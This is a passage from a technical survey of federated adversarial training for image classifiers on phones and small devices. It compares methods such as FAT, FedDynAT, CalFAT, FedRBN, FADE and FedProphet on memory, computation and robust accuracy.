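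PGD-10 would lengthen the nine-minute run to between 70 and 100 minutes and use 0.5 to 0.8 watt-hours, which is manageable for a device with mains power or a good battery. The programmer would have to add code for the gradient with respect to the pixels, which ordinary training never computes. The size of the network is the bigger problem, because even the small networks on which PGD training sometimes failed for Mądry and colleagues were larger than those that fit on many microcontrollers. On these microcontrollers, it is better to run a robust model that someone else has trained.

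Phones have enough memory for much larger models, and the LoRA runs on phones described earlier show that existing software can train them, but those runs did not include adversarial training. Guo and colleagues did adversarial training on Jetson boards, and the other adversarial fine-tuning results come from desktop and server GPUs. None of these teams measured adversarial training on a phone.

The missing experiment could run on existing phones. Fine-tuning a small robust image model with FGSM on a few hundred photographs should fit in a current phone's memory. On an iPhone, having to keep the app on the screen is a bigger practical obstacle than memory.

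## Federated adversarial training and its difficulties with uneven data and weak devices

A few hundred photographs may be enough to adapt a model that is already robust, but training one from scratch takes far more. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that users who trained adversarially on only their own small datasets did not get robust models. Federated adversarial training lets such users train one model together.

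Adding an attack to federated learning is easy. Training becomes difficult when clients hold different kinds of data, because their models then diverge, and when many clients lack the computing power to run the attack or the memory to hold the model.

### The algorithm and its first tests

Federated adversarial training changes only how clients train locally in each round of federated learning. Each client runs PGD on a batch of its own data, using its copy of the model to compute the gradients, and then updates that copy on the altered images. It repeats this for one or more epochs, or passes over its data, and returns its weights to the server, which averages them with the other clients' weights as usual.

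The adversarial images stay on the device, and the returned weights are the same size as in ordinary federated learning, so PGD-10 multiplies the computation in each round without adding network traffic.

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, ran the first known tests of this method. Their clients altered only K of the N images in each batch, so the gradient for an update was

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\;+\sum_{i=K+1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_i,\,y_i)$$

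In the easiest setting, the team split each dataset into equal parts for 51 clients, all of which took part in every round, and altered half of each batch. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 70.29% clean accuracy and 35.59% under PGD, compared with 75.20% and 38.58% for a model trained on all the data in one place. The largest loss was on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where robust accuracy fell from 80.35% with centralized training to 69.41% with federated training. On that dataset and on MNIST, the clients sent in their weights after every batch, which gave their models almost no time to diverge but would cause far too much traffic for phones.

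The team then tried a more realistic dataset of handwritten characters from 3,500 users, three of whom trained in each round. Training failed to converge when half or all of each batch was adversarial, but it worked when clients made 10% of the images adversarial for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the remaining 2,300. The resulting model had 72.28% clean accuracy and 33.69% robust accuracy, compared with 82.11% and 37.21% for central training. Central training had also failed to converge until it started with the same low share of adversarial images, so federation did not cause the failure. Both robust accuracies are overestimates, since they fell by a further 10 to 20% when the team attacked with 100 steps and 40 random restarts.

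### Attackers among the clients

Every client receives the full model, so any of them can mount a white-box attack on it. A malicious client can also damage the model during training by sending bad weights. Some servers guard against this by replacing the plain average of client updates with a rule that ignores unusual ones. Zizzo and colleagues tested three such rules, each against the maximum number of malicious clients it is designed to withstand.

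The Trimmed Mean rule keeps only the values closest to the median for each weight in the network. Twenty-four malicious clients out of 51 evaded it by sending values 1.5 standard deviations from the average, close enough to pass as normal. On MNIST, clean accuracy was still 93.98%, but robust accuracy never rose above 46.20%, compared with 92.82% without attackers.

Krum adopts the single update most similar to its neighbours, and its failure is harder to notice. The attackers retrained one layer to mask the gradients. The model then scored 81.99% under ordinary PGD but 0.29% under an attack that rescales the outputs before computing the gradient, so a server that tested only with PGD would have accepted it. Bulyan, which combines the two rules, kept 79.01% robust accuracy with 12 malicious clients.

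Few attackers could control nearly half of all clients. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) point out that even the 10 to 25% often assumed in such research could mean more than ten million users of Google's phone keyboard. They study an attack that needs only one current or former participant, who makes adversarial examples on their own copy of the model and sends them to other users.

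One user can mount a white-box attack on another if everyone runs the same averaged model, but if each user keeps a locally trained version, the attack has to transfer from the attacker's model to the victim's. For the second case, Xiong and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much the loss can differ between the two models. The limit shrinks as the two users' mixes of classes become more alike, so an attacker should do best against people with similar data. People with different data may still be vulnerable, because the actual difference can be smaller than the limit.

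### Drift and the number of local epochs

Averaging works well only while the clients' models are similar. If each client makes one pass over its data per round, the models stay close together, but the clients have to exchange weights hundreds of times. More passes per round reduce this traffic but let the models drift further apart.

Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. They divided the images among five clients, each holding 92% of the images in two classes and 2% of those in every other class. With one epoch per round, ordinary training converged within 300 rounds, while adversarial training with PGD-10 needed about 800. With a network the size of ResNet-18, whose weights take up about 45 MB, each client would upload 36 GB over 800 rounds and download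 the same amount.

Accuracy rose much faster with 5 or 20 epochs per round than with one and reached almost the same level, but robust accuracy then fell. After 50 rounds, robust accuracy was 27.8% with 20 epochs per round and 24.5% with 50 epochs per round, whereas training with one epoch per round eventually reached 36%.

Adversarial training makes drift worse because each client builds its attacks from its own images and against its own copy of the model. As local training continues, the attacks become more specific to that client, and its model learns to resist image changes that the other clients don't train on. Shah and colleagues tested this by comparing, layer by layer, how similarly the clients' models responded to the same inputs. After 50 local epochs, the models were generally less alike with adversarial training than with ordinary training. The difference was largest in the layers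 near the output, while the first four layers drifted little under either method.

Uneven data mainly reduces robust accuracy. Across the three networks in the study, adversarial training on uneven data lost 14 to 19% of the robust accuracy it achieved on evenly divided data, while ordinary training lost 4 to 10% of its clean accuracy.

Shah and colleagues propose FedDynAT, which starts with many local epochs and reduces the number as training proceeds. In round t, each client trains for

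$$E_t=E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F\rfloor}$$

epochs, rounded to a whole number. With E₀ = 50, γ = 0.5 and F = 5, clients train for 50 epochs in each of the first five rounds, 25 in each of the next five, then about 12, and so on down to one. The idea rests on earlier findings that the adversarial examples made late in training matter most for the final model. Drift does little harm at the start, when long local training saves the most rounds.

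FedDynAT also adds a penalty from an existing method called FedCurv. Client k pays for moving away from the weights θⱼ that every other client j had at the end of the previous round:

$$R_k(\theta)=\sum_{j\neq k}(\theta-\theta_j)^{T}\,\mathrm{diag}(I_j)\,(\theta-\theta_j)$$

Iⱼ holds one number per weight, which measures how much client j's results depend on that weight. A client can therefore freely change weights that matter little to the other clients, but each client has to send Iⱼ along with its weights, which doubles the upload.

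With five clients, FedDynAT reached 66.8% clean and 35.9% robust accuracy in 100 rounds. Plain averaging with one epoch per round took 800 rounds to reach 67.5% and 36%. FedDynAT doubles the upload per round, but each client still sends a quarter as much data in total. Computation falls by less, because 100 rounds on the schedule above would still take about 570 passes over the local data, compared with 800 for plain averaging.

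Most of the benefit comes from the schedule, as these robust accuracies after 50 rounds show:

| Clients | Plain averaging, fixed epochs | Plain averaging with the schedule | FedDynAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.5% | 34.3% | 38.0% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 34.8% | 35.3% |
| 10 | 25.4% | 30.0% | 32.5% |

With five clients, the penalty adds only half a point to what the schedule achieves alone, so a developer with little bandwidth could leave the penalty out. The first column probably makes plain averaging look worse than it is, because the team chose the number of epochs for plain averaging by clean accuracy. Even with ten clients, each held about 5,000 images, far more labelled photographs than a phone is likely to contain.

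### Uneven classes and CalFAT

A schedule limits how far the models drift but leaves the cause in place. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, trace the drift to what a classifier learns when some classes are rare. The probability that image x belongs to class y depends partly on how common the class is. For client i,

$$p_i(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p(x\mid y)\,p_i(y)$$

Even if cats and dogs look the same on everybody's phone, so that p(x|y) does not vary between clients, the right answer for a blurry picture that could show either animal still varies. A client whose pictures are 90% cats and 10% dogs should train its model to guess "cat", while a client with the opposite mix should train its model to guess "dog". The two models therefore move further apart as the clients train.

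CalFAT puts the class frequencies into the loss so that the network doesn't have to learn them. Before local training, client i counts its images and computes πᵢ, the share of each class plus a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. It then trains on its adversarial images x̃ with the loss

$$L_i=-\log\ \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(f(\tilde{x})+\log \pi_i\big)$$

where f(x̃) is the list of scores that the network gives the classes. For the client with 90% cats, log π is 2.2 higher for cats than for dogs. Ordinary training would teach the network to score an ambiguous animal 2.2 higher as a cat. In CalFAT the added term already supplies that difference, so the network can score both classes equally, and so can the network of the client with mostly dogs. The class counts stay on the device, and the finished model runs without the added term.

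The attack also uses log π when it searches for the change that moves the model's adjusted output furthest from its output on the clean image. Leaving log π out of the attack did less harm than leaving it out of the weight update.

A client's model can quickly forget whole classes during local training. Chen and colleagues gave five clients the same well-trained model and let each train it for one epoch on its own CIFAR-10 images. With an existing form of adversarial training, one client's model then recognised 97% of the images in one class and none in six others, and averaged 19% overall. With CalFAT, the same client's model averaged 60%.

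The main experiments used a small convolutional network trained with PGD-10. The parameter β sets how uneven the classes are, and smaller values mean more uneven data. On CIFAR-10, CalFAT and plain federated PGD training compare as follows:

| Setting | Plain, clean | Plain, AutoAttack | CalFAT, clean | CalFAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 clients, β = 0.05 | 47.13% | 21.28% | 61.00% | 25.66% |
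| 5 clients, β = 0.1 | 46.96% | 22.47% | 64.69% | 22.91% |
| 20 clients | 29.38% | 14.22% | 60.26% | 15.41% |
| 100 clients | 23.86% | 10.78% | 40.69% | 12.51% |

The gain in clean accuracy is large in every row, but the gain in robustness is doubtful. In the top row, CalFAT appears to improve accuracy under AutoAttack by more than four points, but another table in the same paper gives it only 20.35% at that setting, below the plain method. At β = 0.1 the difference is less than half a point. CalFAT does better against PGD-20, with 31.12% compared with 26.74%, but most of that lead disappears under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test.

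CalFAT also recovers only part of the accuracy lost to uneven data. With evenly divided classes, plain federated PGD training reached 75.89% clean accuracy and 42.16% accuracy under PGD-20. With an uneven split (β = 0.1), clean accuracy fell by 29 points, of which CalFAT recovered 18, and PGD-20 accuracy fell by 15 points, of which it recovered 4.

The method assumes that images of a class look alike on every client and that only the number of images differs. Phones are likely to break this assumption, because one owner may photograph dogs indoors and another in snow. With 100 clients, the setting closest to a fleet of phones, the model misclassifies most unaltered images. Chen and colleagues regard federated adversarial training as more relevant to a few organisations with powerful computers than to large numbers of small devices.

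### Giving every client some shared images

A more direct remedy is to make the data less uneven. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025), the server builds a pool of 1,000 labelled images per class and sends part of it to every client. Each client adds these images to its own and trains adversarially on the mixture.

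The effect on CIFAR-10 was dramatic when each of five clients had only two classes of its own:

| Share of the pool sent to each client | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.67% | 24.54% |
| 10% | 62.40% | 50.92% |
| 40% | 70.09% | 54.79% |
| 100% | 73.77% | 56.16% |

Sharing just 100 images per class produced most of the improvement. Sharing more raised clean accuracy further, though not steadily, and added little to robust accuracy.

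These robust accuracies are not comparable with those for CalFAT because Dang and colleagues measured them with FGSM and added random noise to the test images after the attack. The noise disturbs the attacker's pattern, but an attacker who knows about it can allow for it. Some of their other results also suggest weak testing. With ten clients and evenly divided data, they report 66.23% accuracy on clean images and 77% under PGD, but a working attack should not make a model more accurate.

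They also report higher clean accuracy than CalFAT, 68.52% against 64.69%. But they trained a ResNet-18, while the CalFAT figure matches the one Chen and colleagues obtained with their small network. Chen and colleagues reported 76.73% with a ResNet-18. Shared images clearly help clean accuracy when clients have only one or two classes, but the comparison does not show that sharing images works better than reweighting.

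The pool's effect on privacy depends on where its images come from. Dang and colleagues put 10,000 of the 50,000 training images in the pool instead of giving them to the clients. If a company did the same with its users' photographs, a fifth of the photographs would go to the server and then to other users' phones. This would defeat the main purpose of federated learning, at least for the people whose photographs were in the pool.

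A company could ask for volunteers or use public images instead. Public images don't reduce users' privacy, but they help only as far as they resemble the users' own. A fair test of how much the private data still contribute compares the federation using the shared pool with a model trained on the pool alone. Comparing it with a federation that shares nothing can make the private data look more useful than they are.

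### Passing robustness from strong devices to weak ones

Everything so far applies only if each client can run the attack. In a real fleet, some devices could run PGD, but many could manage only ordinary training. Hong and colleagues looked for a way to let the weaker devices benefit from the adversarial training done on the stronger ones.

Their method, FedRBN, uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales the activations passing through it:

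$$\mathrm{BN}(x)=w\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon_0}}+b$$

The program estimates the mean μ and the variance σ² from the training data, learns w and b, and uses the tiny constant ε₀ to avoid dividing by zero. Even when invisible, an adversarial change shifts the activations inside the network, so statistics estimated from clean images fit attacked images badly. A known remedy is to keep separate statistics for clean and adversarial images, and to use the adversarial set once the model is in service. But a device that never runs an attack has no adversarial images to estimate that set from.

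FedRBN fills this gap in four steps:

1. Strong devices train on clean and adversarial images and send the server both sets of statistics along with their weights. Weak devices send their weights and their clean statistics.
2. The server compares the clean statistics of each weak device with those of every strong device, layer by layer. Similar statistics suggest similar data.
3. It gives the weak device a weighted average of the strong devices' adversarial statistics, in which the most similar devices count most.
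4. The weak device freezes these borrowed statistics and trains on its clean images with both sets.

The loss in the last step is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L\big(f(x;\mathrm{BN}_{c}),y\big)+\lambda\,L\big(f(x;\mathrm{BN}_{a}),y\big)$$

where BN_c uses the device's own clean statistics, BN_a uses the borrowed ones, and λ is normally 0.5. The second term adapts the rest of the network to the borrowed statistics without any attack. Every image has to go through the network twice, so a weak device does about 6 units of computation per update, while a strong device using PGD-7 does about 20.

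Hong and colleagues tested this with 50 users who had images of digits in five styles, from handwriting to house numbers. Robust accuracy under PGD-7 was 62.0% when all users trained adversarially. It was 41.9% when 20% trained adversarially and the model used only clean statistics. Borrowed statistics raised it to 51.0%, and adding the second loss term raised it to 55.8%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than when everyone trained adversarially (87.3% against 84.9%).

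On DomainNet, a harder collection that mixes photographs, paintings and sketches, borrowed statistics alone did not improve robust accuracy, which was 22.1% without them and 21.4% with them. Adding the second loss term raised it to 28.1%, compared with 35.7% when all users trained adversarially. The styles differ so much that one user's adversarial statistics fit another user's images poorly.

On digits, FedRBN kept 48.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while plain federated adversarial training with the same share of strong users kept 32.9%, so FedRBN's robustness was not just gradient masking. FedRBN also did better than a lighter form of adversarial training that all users could run, at about the same total computation. It reached 56.1% robust and 86.2% clean accuracy, against 47.1% and 63.6%. Letting a few devices run a full attack was therefore a better use of computation than having every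 device run a lighter one.

FedRBN did much worse in a harsher test by Tang and colleagues, who simulated 100 clients, most of which had too little free memory to train the whole model adversarially. On CIFAR-10, FedRBN had 39.82% accuracy under AutoAttack, 15 points lower than a model trained with every client running the attack on the full network. On Caltech-256, it had 78.38% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack, a pattern typical of an ordinary model with no defence.

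A plausible reason is that the server still averages all the other weights. When only a few clients train adversarially, the many ordinary updates outweigh theirs, and the statistics cannot compensate. The clients in this test also differed mainly in which classes their data contained, while FedRBN is designed for differences in style.

FedRBN saves computation but hardly any memory, because attack steps add little to peak memory use. A phone without enough memory for adversarial training will often not have enough for ordinary training either.

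The statistics also describe the user's data, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that sharing them could reveal private information. They suggest adding a little random noise to each estimate.

### Smaller models on smaller devices

A device that is short on memory can train a smaller network. The server then has to combine networks of different sizes into one large model, and existing federated methods do this in two ways.

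HeteroFL, FedDrop and FedRolex give each client a sub-model by removing some of the filters from every layer of the large network. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, a client with 40% of the memory needed to train the full network kept 40% of the filters. HeteroFL always gives the same filters to clients whose sub-models are the same size, FedDrop picks filters at random, and FedRolex shifts its selection each round so that all filters are trained. The server averages each weight over the clients that trained it.

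FedDF and FedET use distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of others. Each client trains the largest network that fits in its memory from a family of designs, such as a VGG with 11, 13 or 16 layers. Networks with different designs have no matching weights to average, so the server distills them into the large model using a public set of images. Tang and colleagues set aside about a tenth of each dataset as the public set.

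They combined all these methods with PGD-10 training and compared the resulting global models. The first row shows training in which every client runs the attack on the whole network and swaps memory if necessary:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network on every client | 79.74% | 55.01% | 46.56% | 18.36% |
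| HeteroFL | 51.63% | 38.47% | 27.80% | 8.15% |
| FedDrop | 65.92% | 53.23% | 27.10% | 10.05% |
| FedRolex | 67.14% | 53.51% | 30.18% | 9.84% |
| FedDF | 47.77% | 18.72% | 6.74% | 4.10% |
| FedET | 40.73% | 5.12% | 11.48% | 2.44% |
| FedRBN | 84.81% | 39.82% | 78.38% | 0% |

The robustness of a small local model does not carry over to the large one, because robustness depends on how all the parts of a network work together. Each client uses PGD to search for the input change that most harms its own sub-model, then trains the sub-model to resist it. When the server combines the sub-models, each filter receives input from filters that were missing during local training. An attacker can then exploit combinations of filters that no weak client's attack tested. Clients with different sub-models also optimize different objectives, so their updates vary more and average less well. Tang and colleagues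 call this problem objective inconsistency, and it adds to the drift caused by uneven data.

Distillation loses even more robustness. The large model learns to match the outputs of the clients' models on a limited set of images, but two networks can produce the same output for an image and different outputs after the small changes that robustness depends on. FedET's results fit this explanation, since its CIFAR-10 model classified 40.73% of clean images correctly and only 5.12% under AutoAttack.

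On CIFAR-10, FedRolex and FedDrop come within two points of the first row under AutoAttack. But FedRolex scored about the same as the small network that Tang and colleagues trained for comparison, with 67.14% clean accuracy and 54.13% under PGD-20, compared with 66.57% and 54.33% for the small network. The larger network therefore brought almost no benefit, although each user would have to store and run it. On Caltech-256, FedRolex gained about 4.5 points of clean accuracy over a small network but lost 1.7 points under PGD-20.

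The results on Caltech-256 also depend heavily on how many devices are weak. When Tang and colleagues made weak devices more common in the simulation, FedRolex's clean accuracy fell from 30.18% to 12.51%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 9.84% to 4.81%. With the same change on CIFAR-10, both fell by less than two points.

A developer whose users mostly have weak phones would do about as well with a small network that every phone can train in full, which is simpler because there are no parts to reassemble. To get the accuracy of a large network, weak devices have to train parts of it in a way that keeps the whole network robust. Tang and colleagues propose FedProphet, a method that aims to do this.

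## Training a large model one module at a time

HeteroFL, FedDrop and FedRolex fit a large network onto a weak device by removing filters from every layer, and much of the large network's advantage disappears when the server combines the results. Module-wise training instead divides the network into modules, each a group of adjacent layers with all their filters. The device trains one module while the rest of the network stays in storage.

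### How a device trains one module

Suppose a developer splits VGG16 into seven modules. The first takes the image as input, and each later module takes the previous module's output, called features. Only the last module produces class scores, so each of the other six gets a temporary linear output layer that turns its features into class scores. The device compares these scores with the correct label and sends the gradient back through only the output layer and that module. After training, the developer removes the temporary layers and joins the modules.

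In adversarial training, the attack changes the module's input. If z_{m−1} is the list of features that enters module m, w_m the module's weights and θ_m its output layer, the goal is

$$\min_{w_m,\theta_m}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{m-1}} l_m\big(z_{m-1}+\delta,\,y;\,w_m,\theta_m\big)$$

For the first module, z₀ is the image and the attack is ordinary PGD. For later modules, the attack gradient backpropagates only to the start of the module. This avoids the problem with freezing early layers in PGD training, which saved very little because the gradient still had to reach the pixels.

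Training one module at a time makes training memory depend on the largest module instead of the network's depth. *Discriminative Flow Matching Via Local Generative Predictors* (2026) gives the formula for a network trained in blocks. The memory needed for activations is proportional to the number of blocks if they train together, but is only one block's worth if they train separately.

To compute the features that enter module m, the device still has to run all the earlier modules forwards. This requires no gradients, so the program can load one module, run the batch through it, keep the output and delete the weights before loading the next. *Beyond End-to-End* (2026), which adapts language models on edge devices a few layers at a time, uses this procedure to examine models too big for the device's memory.

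Module-wise training lets the device avoid swapping, but it does not reduce the total computation. If an ordinary training step on the whole network takes 3 units of computation, a PGD-10 step on the whole network takes 23. With seven modules that need equal amounts of computation, a PGD-10 step on one module takes 23/7, or about 3.3 units, plus up to 0.9 units to compute its input. That is only slightly more than an ordinary step on the whole network, but every module needs its own steps, and one step for each of the seven takes 26 units in total.

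### Why robust modules can make a fragile network

A module can be robust under its own loss and still pass a large disturbance to the next module. For example, suppose a module's output layer depends only on the sum of two features, a and b. If an attack raises a by 100 and lowers b by 100, the sum and the module's loss stay the same. But the next module receives a and b separately, so its input changes greatly. With ten classes and thousands of features, the features can change in many such ways without affecting a linear output layer's output.

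The modules also learn the wrong thing to some extent, even without an attacker. Training pushes an early module towards features from which a single linear layer can already guess the class, but the full network might do better with simpler features that later layers combine. The gradient that the module gets from its own loss l_m therefore differs from the one it would get from the loss l of the whole network. For module-wise training, objective inconsistency is the size of that difference:

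$$\big\|\nabla_{w_m} l-\nabla_{w_m} l_m\big\|$$

It is zero when the device trains the whole network at once.

### FADE: different cuts for different devices

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FADE*, brought module-wise training into federated adversarial training. Most of the same team later developed FedProphet. Earlier module-wise methods cut the network in the same places on every device, whereas FADE lets a sensor use four small modules, a phone two larger ones and a computer the whole network. Each round works as follows:

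1. Every selected client picks one of its modules at random.
2. It computes the features that enter the module.
3. It runs PGD-10 on those features and trains the module with its output layer.
4. The server averages each layer separately, over the clients whose module contained that layer.

To reduce objective inconsistency, FADE adds a penalty on the size of the output layer's weights, λ‖θ_m‖². Small output weights make the module's loss less sensitive to its features, which keeps the loss's gradient small and limits how much it can differ from the gradient of the full network. In every setting, clean accuracy first rose and then fell as λ increased from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the best value of λ differed by a factor of 100 between settings.

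The team trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16, on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated clients, 30 of them in each round:

| What the clients train | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All: whole network, adversarially | 64.73% | 33.27% |
| 20%: whole network, adversarially; 80%: whole network, ordinary training | 74.77% | 19.22% |
| 20%: whole network; 80%: one of two modules | 65.42% | 32.22% |
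| 20%: whole network; 80%: one of four modules | 63.19% | 29.33% |
| A mix of one, two, three and four modules | 65.53% | 32.03% |

FADE with two modules nearly matched adversarial training of the whole network on every client. Using four small modules on most clients lowered robust accuracy by about four percentage points. PGD-10 is a mild test for models trained against it, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the percentages.

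The reported memory savings are too high. Tang and colleagues measured memory by the number of weights a device loads, and by that measure training VGG-11 in four modules takes over 70% less memory than training it whole. This leaves out activations, which are concentrated in the early layers, where the image still has its full width and height. Going by the published list of layers, the first of the four modules holds 22% of the weights but produces about 92% of the convolutional layers' outputs. A rough count that includes gradients, running averages and activations for batches of 50 gives a saving of 50 to 60%. With photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, splitting the network at the same points would save little more than a tenth.

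FADE also needs a perturbation limit for the features that enter each later module. The team searched for these limits, settling on 3/255 or 4/255 for CIFAR-10, and chose λ by trying seven values. This tuning is only tedious on a server with one GPU, where they ran all their experiments, but a company can't repeat a federated training job on thousands of phones for every candidate setting.

Its proof that robust modules make a robust network also has a gap, because it assumes that each output layer's loss curves upwards in every direction. Tang and colleagues call this realistic for a simple linear layer, but the loss is flat along a blind direction like the one above.

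### FedProphet's cuts and training order

FedProphet addresses each of these problems, starting with where to cut the network into modules. The server goes through the network from the input, adding one piece at a time to the current module. A piece is a single layer in VGG or, in ResNet, a residual block, which is a few layers with a shortcut around them. When the next piece would make the module need more memory than the weakest client can spare, the server starts a new module. This rule gives the smallest possible number of modules. The memory estimate covers activations as well as weights, gradients and the update rule's averages, so it avoids FADE's mistake.

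In FADE, clients train different modules in the same round, so the features entering a later module keep shifting as the earlier ones change. FedProphet instead trains the first module until it stops improving, freezes it, and then moves on to the second, an approach called cascade learning.

### Bounded growth at every module

The robustness argument needs one condition. For every module except the last, there must be a finite limit ε_m on how far its output can move when its input moves by at most ε_{m−1}:

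$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{m-1}}\big\|z_m(z_{m-1}+\delta)-z_m(z_{m-1})\big\|\ \le\ \varepsilon_m$$

The rest follows by passing the disturbance along the network:

1. The attacker changes the image by at most ε₀. By the condition, the output of module 1 moves by at most ε₁.
2. Module 2 therefore receives an input that has moved by at most ε₁. Its own condition covers changes of that size, so its output moves by at most ε₂.
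3. The same step repeats until the last module, M, whose input has moved by at most ε_{M−1}.
4. The last module ends in the network's real output layer, so its loss is the loss of the whole network. If no change of up to ε_{M−1} raises that loss by more than c, then no permitted change to the image can raise it by more than c.

The argument holds even if the disturbance grows as it passes through the network, as long as each module limits the growth and the next module can handle a disturbance of that size. Training a module involves only its own input and output, so no device has to hold the whole network to establish this condition.

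Tang and colleagues decided against the obvious way to satisfy the condition, which is to penalise the movement of the output directly. They rejected it because the program would have to keep the intermediate results for both the clean and the altered input, which has the same effect on memory as doubling the batch.

### The strong-convexity term

Instead, FedProphet adds a term to each module's loss that grows with the square of the features:

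$$l_m=\text{cross-entropy}\big(W_m^{T}z_m+b_m,\,y\big)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|z_m\|_2^2$$

W_m and b_m are the weights and biases of the temporary output layer. In the example with two features at zero, an attack that moves a to 100 and b to −100 leaves the cross-entropy unchanged but raises the second term by 10,000μ. The loss no longer has blind directions, so PGD, which looks for the change that raises the loss most, will find such attacks, and the module will learn to resist them.

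The added term makes the loss strongly convex in the features: it lies above a parabola that curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. Let r be the distance that an attack moves the features, g the size of the loss gradient with respect to them, and c_m the largest rise in loss that the trained module allows. In the worst case the features start off moving downhill, which lowers the loss by at most g times r, while the curvature adds at least μr²/2. The total cannot exceed c_m, so

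$$\frac{\mu}{2}r^2-g\,r\le c_m\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r\le\frac{g}{\mu}+\sqrt{\frac{2c_m}{\mu}+\frac{g^2}{\mu^2}}$$

This is the finite limit ε_m that the argument requires. It is small if the module resists attacks well (small c_m), if its features are already close to minimizing the loss (small g), or if μ is large.

In practice the limit can be far too loose to use. With g = 0, c_m = 0.5 and μ = 10⁻⁵, a value within the range that worked in the experiments, the formula gives a limit of 316 on how far the features can move. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that training the next module against the largest disturbance the theory allows can make the network much less accurate or stop training from converging.

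They also derive a limit on objective inconsistency:

$$\big\|\nabla_{w_m}l-\nabla_{w_m}l_m\big\|\le\Big\|\frac{\partial z_m}{\partial w_m}\Big\|\sqrt{2\,(c_m+c_M)(\beta_m+\beta'_m)}$$

Here c_m and c_M are the largest rises in the module's loss and the whole network's loss when an attack moves the features, and β_m and β′_m measure how sharply the two losses can curve. If neither loss changes much when the features move, both gradients with respect to the features must be close to zero, and so close to each other. Training for robustness therefore also reduces inconsistency.

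I find this half of the theory less convincing because two small gradients can still point in opposite directions. A module that follows the wrong one for thousands of steps will end up with the wrong weights. The ablations below support this.

### Choosing the size of the attack automatically

Each module after the first needs a limit on how much an attack can perturb its input features. Features have no natural scale like the 0 to 255 of a colour value, so FedProphet bases the limit on measurements. When module m−1 is finished, the clients attack its input and record the furthest its output moves for each training example. The server averages these distances and multiplies by a factor α to get the limit for module m.

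During training the server adjusts α to keep the ratio of clean to robust accuracy about the same when the network gains another module. Clients measure both accuracies on validation images and report them each round. Suppose the network up to the previous module finished with 75% clean and 60% robust accuracy, a ratio of 1.25. If the current figures are 78% and 57%, the ratio is 1.37, more than 5% too high, so the server raises α by 0.1 to strengthen the attacks. If the ratio is more than 5% too low, the server lowers α by 0.1. The first module needs no adjustment because its input is the image, where attacks have the usual limit of 8/255, and its final ratio is the target for the modules that follow.

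The team found that training was more stable when α started low, for example at 0.3, and then rose. This avoids the search that FADE needed, but the proof no longer applies, because it requires each module to withstand the largest disturbance that the previous one can pass on, and the server uses a fraction of the average. PGD also only approximates the worst attack on each module. The evidence for FedProphet's robustness is therefore its test results, as with ordinary adversarial training, and the theory explains why the design is reasonable.

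### Prophets

FedProphet gives clients with spare memory and speed the current module and one or more of the following modules to train together, with a single temporary output layer after the last one. Tang and colleagues call these clients prophets because they train modules that the others will reach only later. Their gradients come from a point nearer the real output, so they are closer to the gradient of the whole network. A client that can train everything up to the final layer has no objective inconsistency.

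In every round, the server decides how many modules each client trains. The modules must fit in the client's free memory at that moment, and training them must take no longer than the slowest client needs for the current module alone. A device four times as fast as the slowest can therefore do up to four times the computation without delaying the round. After training, the server averages each module over the clients that trained it. It averages a module's temporary output layer only over the clients for which that module was the last one assigned.

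### The main experiment

Tang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 among 100 simulated clients, ten of which trained in each round. Each client drew 80% of its images from about a fifth of the classes, two in CIFAR-10 and 46 in Caltech-256. They trained VGG16, which needs 302 MB of memory, on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 60 MB. They trained ResNet34, which needs 1,130 MB, on Caltech-256 with a limit of 224 MB. They divided each network into seven modules and used PGD-10 for all training.

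In one version of the experiment the server drew strong and weak devices equally often, and in another it drew weak devices more often. The table also includes two ablations with the even mix and the small network from the earlier comparison, which needs about a fifth of the large one's memory:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
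| Whole network on every client | 79.74% | 56.76% | 46.56% | 19.76% |
| FedProphet, even mix of devices | 77.79% | 59.22% | 45.04% | 19.74% |
| FedProphet, mostly weak devices | 76.47% | 59.51% | 43.39% | 14.93% |
| FedProphet without automatic attack size | 79.04% | 56.98% | 59.99% | 10.80% |
| FedProphet without prophets | 71.66% | 57.18% | 14.67% | 7.93% |
| Small network on every client | 66.57% | 54.33% | 25.64% | 13.49% |

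With an even mix of devices, FedProphet practically matched whole-network training on both datasets. (Another table in the paper lists the Caltech-256 result as 47.07% clean and 19.10% robust accuracy, which does not change this conclusion.) On CIFAR-10, FedProphet's robust accuracy was 2.5 points higher than that of whole-network training, and its clean accuracy was two points lower. This probably reflects a different balance between robust and clean accuracy rather than a better network, since both figures came within a point of whole-network training when the automatic adjustment was switched off.

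Weak devices made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on Caltech-256 they reduced robust accuracy from 19.74% to 14.93%, only a point and a half above the small network. The large network was still 18 points more accurate on clean images, which would justify the extra effort for many users.

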